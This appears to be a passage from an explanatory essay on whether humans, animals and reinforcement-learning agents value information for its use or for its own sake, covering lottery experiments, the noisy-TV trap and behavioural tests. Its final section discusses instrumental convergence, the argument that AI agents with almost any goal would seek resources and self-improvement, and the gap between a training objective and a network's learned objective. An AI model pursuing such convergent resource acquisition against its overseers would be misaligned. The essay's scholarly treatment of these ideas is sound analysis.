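Experimenters can tell people outright that the information won't help them. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave 40 people a series of lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents. Before each result, participants could watch cards that gradually revealed it or cards that meant nothing. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only if the participant won. A 5-cent fee therefore lowered the expected reward by 25%, from 10 cents to 7.5.

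Participants bought the information less often as the fee rose, but they still bought it at every fee. On average, they gave up 2.9% of the available winnings. Their preference didn't change reliably with practice over seven blocks of trials.

Other experiments have tested whether people will exert effort or endure pain, rather than give up money, for information they cannot use. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, participants could exert extra physical effort to learn about a lottery they couldn't influence. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people whether they would accept a painful burst of heat on the arm to find out how much a coin flip had won them. Participants kept the winnings whether or not they accepted the pain, yet they accepted even the strongest pain on nearly half of the trials.

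They also accepted pain more often when the possible winnings were larger or further apart. The monkeys in the 2015 study were likewise more curious when the stakes were higher. So being willing to give up more for information when the stakes are higher does not by itself show an intention to use it.

### Why useless information might seem valuable

*Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) reviews two main explanations for why animals and people give up reward for information they cannot use. One is that they dislike uncertainty and value whatever ends it. The other is that they enjoy good news more than they mind bad news, so finding out is pleasant on average.

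Each explanation has some support. Mice cared less about the information when the wait for water was shorter, as expected if waiting in uncertainty is unpleasant. For 37 of Bennett and colleagues' 40 participants, a model that included a dislike of uncertainty fitted better than one in which only money mattered. But pigeons don't seem to seek signals that clearly announce only bad outcomes, which suggests that good news matters more to them. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov conclude that both motives operate, in proportions that differ between individuals, species and situations.

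They also suggest why brains might have developed such a taste. An animal can rarely calculate what one piece of information is worth, so its brain may base the estimate partly on what similar information is usually worth in nature. According to *A neural network for information seeking*, an animal that likes to resolve uncertainty will probably also be better at learning when doing so brings more reward. HyperX's training bonuses similarly led the agent to the mountain top before it had learned what the view was useful for.

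If this is right, animals evolved a taste for information because it tends to be useful, but they still give up reward for it when they can't use it. Its usefulness therefore doesn't explain why a particular mouse chooses the informative port on a particular day.

### Agents that get stuck watching noise

Designers have built a comparable taste into artificial agents. In curiosity-driven learning, the agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and it receives a bonus equal to the prediction's error:

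bonus = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

The bonus draws the agent to places it can't yet predict well, and it should fade as the agent's model improves. But it never fades for events that nobody could predict. The standard example is a television showing random images. The agent can never predict the next image, so it keeps receiving the bonus for watching.

Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put such a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the maze's reward, though some eventually learned to collect it consistently.

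Novelty bonuses can cause the same problem. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a grid with a noisy television in one room. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned to reach a specified goal. The novelty-seeking agent also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent. This count treated changes on the screen as new states, so the higher coverage was a sign of distraction.

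An agent that watches television instead of walking to the goal gives up task reward for new observations. But as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out, watching doesn't increase the value of the agent's information, because none of the images would help it choose better later.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, try to remove the trap by subtracting the part of the error that the model can never eliminate:

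bonus = current error − estimated error after unlimited training

A second network learns to make this estimate. Suppose the television and an unfamiliar corridor both start with an error of 1. The television's error will stay at 1, so its bonus is 0 once the second network has learned this. The corridor's error will fall to 0, so its bonus starts at 1 and shrinks as the model learns. In a small grid world, agents trained this way built more accurate models than agents given bonuses for raw error or novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a related bonus for learning progress and describes noise-robust exploration as an open problem.

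Even a perfect version of this bonus would only distinguish what the agent can learn from what it can't. The robot cook would still be rewarded for studying the decorations on the kitchen wall, which are easy to learn but useless for cooking.

### Why a price is neither enough nor necessary

The simplest agent that gives up reward without seeking information is one that acts at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between the safe arm and the unknown arm. It gives up 0.2 in expected reward when it tries the unknown arm, so it gives up 0.1 on its first pull, on average. It gives up the same amount when it has only one pull and can't use what it learns. If it discovers that the unknown arm gives 0, it still chooses that arm on half of its later pulls, losing 0.5 each time and learning nothing new.

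Lost reward alone therefore does not show that an agent is seeking information in order to use it. The loss can also come from noise, a preference for information for its own sake, or a fixed habit such as always starting with arm 11.

An agent can also use information without giving up reward for it, because useful information is sometimes free, as on the first trial of Harlow's task. A Bayes-optimal agent gives up nothing on that trial, but it would still have used the information if getting it had meant giving up reward. An agent that won't give up reward for information isn't necessarily indifferent to it. With two pulls left, for instance, even a Bayes-optimal agent won't try the unknown arm.

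### Stricter tests

A better test is to vary the value of the information and see whether the agent's choices change with it. Researchers can change how much reward depends on the information, whether the agent already has it, and whether the agent will have a chance to act on it. They should also check that the agent uses the information it gathers.

| Agent | Pays more when stakes rise | Stops when it knows the answer | Stops when it can't use the answer | Uses the result |
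|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | no | no | no | no |
| Always starts with the informative arm | no | no | no | yes |
| Thompson sampling | no | yes | no | yes |
| Has a taste for advance news | yes | partly | no | has no use for it |
| Bayes-optimal | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tested whether ten monkeys would look for an answer they already had. An experimenter hid food in one of four tubes, and the monkey could bend down to look inside before choosing. The monkey saw which tube the food went into on obvious trials, while on ambiguous trials the experimenter put her fingers into all four. They predicted that monkeys able to monitor their own knowledge would look more often on ambiguous trials than on obvious ones.

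A monkey might reasonably look even on obvious trials if looking takes little effort, because its memory is unreliable. To qualify for the test, the monkeys had to find the food from memory at least 80% of the time. At 80% accuracy, a look on an obvious trial raises the chance of getting the food from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.2 of a reward. On an ambiguous trial, a look raises the chance from 25% to 100%, a gain of 0.75.

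The monkeys might also have learned a simple rule, such as "look when the fingers go into every tube". Subias and colleagues therefore varied the quality of the food and the height of the tubes, which made looking easier or harder. In earlier experiments, great apes had looked more when looking was easier and the food was better. However, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) found that monkeys also looked at signals of reward that gave them no new information (*Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*).

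Varying whether people can act on information is the most revealing test, because it separates wanting information in order to use it from wanting it for its own sake. Cogliati Dezza, Maher and Sharot (2022) did this in *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes*. Participants saw a lottery of six cards and could pay up to 3 points to remove three cards that were not the outcome. Then either the participant or a computer decided whether to play the lottery. Participants knew in advance how likely they were to make that decision themselves.

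The usefulness of information is the probability of getting to make the decision multiplied by the expected gain from deciding with the information instead of without it. If the information would add 12 points on average, it is worth 9 points to someone with a 75% chance of deciding and nothing to someone with no chance. Across five experiments with 727 people, participants bought information partly for its usefulness, but also to reduce uncertainty and to feel better.

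People can evidently want information both for its use and for its own sake. An agent that gives up reward for information it can't use may therefore still seek useful information as a means to reward. To measure how much it values the use, researchers could subtract the reward it gives up when it can't use the information from the reward it gives up when it can. If a monkey gave up 25% of its water for news it couldn't use and 40% for the same news when it could act on it, only the extra 15 percentage points would reflect the use. Researchers make the same subtraction in the horizon task when they compare long games with short ones.

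### Could a learned rule pass every test?

A trained network could pass all of these tests without weighing information against immediate reward. Suppose researchers train it on ten lifetimes and ten probabilities for the unknown arm, and in half of the tasks tell it what that arm gives. A task can then start in only a few hundred different situations, and a network with thousands of parameters could memorize the right first choice for each one.

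The natural reply is to test the network on situations that were not in its training, which is most informative when the correct answer departs from the training pattern. In the safe-arm bandit, each additional pull available makes trying the unknown arm more worthwhile, so a network could learn the rule "give up more when more pulls remain". A test could let the network give up some reward before its first pull to be told what the unknown arm gives, instead of having to try it.

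| Pulls in the lifetime | Expected reward if told | Best expected reward if not told | Highest worthwhile fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 6.50 | 6.15 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 65.00 | 64.65 | 0.35 |

The highest worthwhile fee stops rising once the agent has three pulls, because it can then learn the same thing by trying the arm. A network that followed the simple rule would overpay in long lifetimes. A network that paid the right fee the first time it faced this task would be responding to what the information added. Researchers would first have to train it on fees in other tasks so that it could interpret the offer.

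A sceptic can always propose a more elaborate rule that covers the new cases too. One answer is that responding correctly to new cases is what "instrumental" means when applied to behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), arguing that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. Ned Block had argued against such views in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up each reply in a huge stored list, and argued that it would have no intelligence however well it talked.

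For trained networks, the disagreement matters most when there are few tests. A stored list needs an entry for every case, so it becomes a less plausible explanation with each new kind of case the network handles correctly. Block's objection still applies to any claim about how the network reaches its choices. Researchers would have to look inside the network to examine that.

### Whether most goals favour information

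Some writers on AI expect capable agents to seek information whatever their goals are. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would have reason to improve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means, including better knowledge and reasoning, are useful for almost any final goal.

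For information, the thesis has a mathematical basis, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1967:

E[maxₐ E(U | a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a)

U measures how well the agent's goal is met, a is an action, and s is a piece of information. The left side is the success the agent can expect if it sees s before choosing an action, and the right side is the success it can expect if it doesn't. An agent that sees s can always ignore it, so free information never lowers its expected success. This is true for any U, so the argument applies to many goals.

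The two sides are equal, however, when no possible value of s would change the agent's choice. The formula also leaves out what the agent gives up to obtain the information. Bostrom notes that an agent may have little need for its own knowledge if it can rely on expert advice, or may have to give up too much to acquire it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what rational agents with randomly selected desires would do. He found a bias towards options that leave more choices open later, but none towards several of the other means on Bostrom's list. Since information is useful only to an agent with choices left to make, the bias he found gives the thesis some indirect support.

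The thesis concerns what an agent has reason to do, given its goal, but training on reward won't necessarily produce an agent that acts for that reason. In Norman and Clune's bandit with a guaranteed reward, the training objective strongly favoured exploring, yet most of the RL² agents learned never to explore. Even when training does produce information-seeking, the network may have acquired only a habit of seeking information or a taste for it, as the mice apparently did through evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, draws the same general distinction between the objective that training optimizes and any objective that the trained network pursues.

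Changing the goal would help distinguish these cases. The map in Liu and colleagues' bus grid is useful to an agent that has to reach any of the four destinations, but not to one rewarded for staying where it is. Researchers could train an agent on many goals, each described in its input, and then give it a new goal that makes the map useless. An agent that reads the map only to reach its goal should then ignore it, while one that reads it out of habit or because it likes to would still make the detour.
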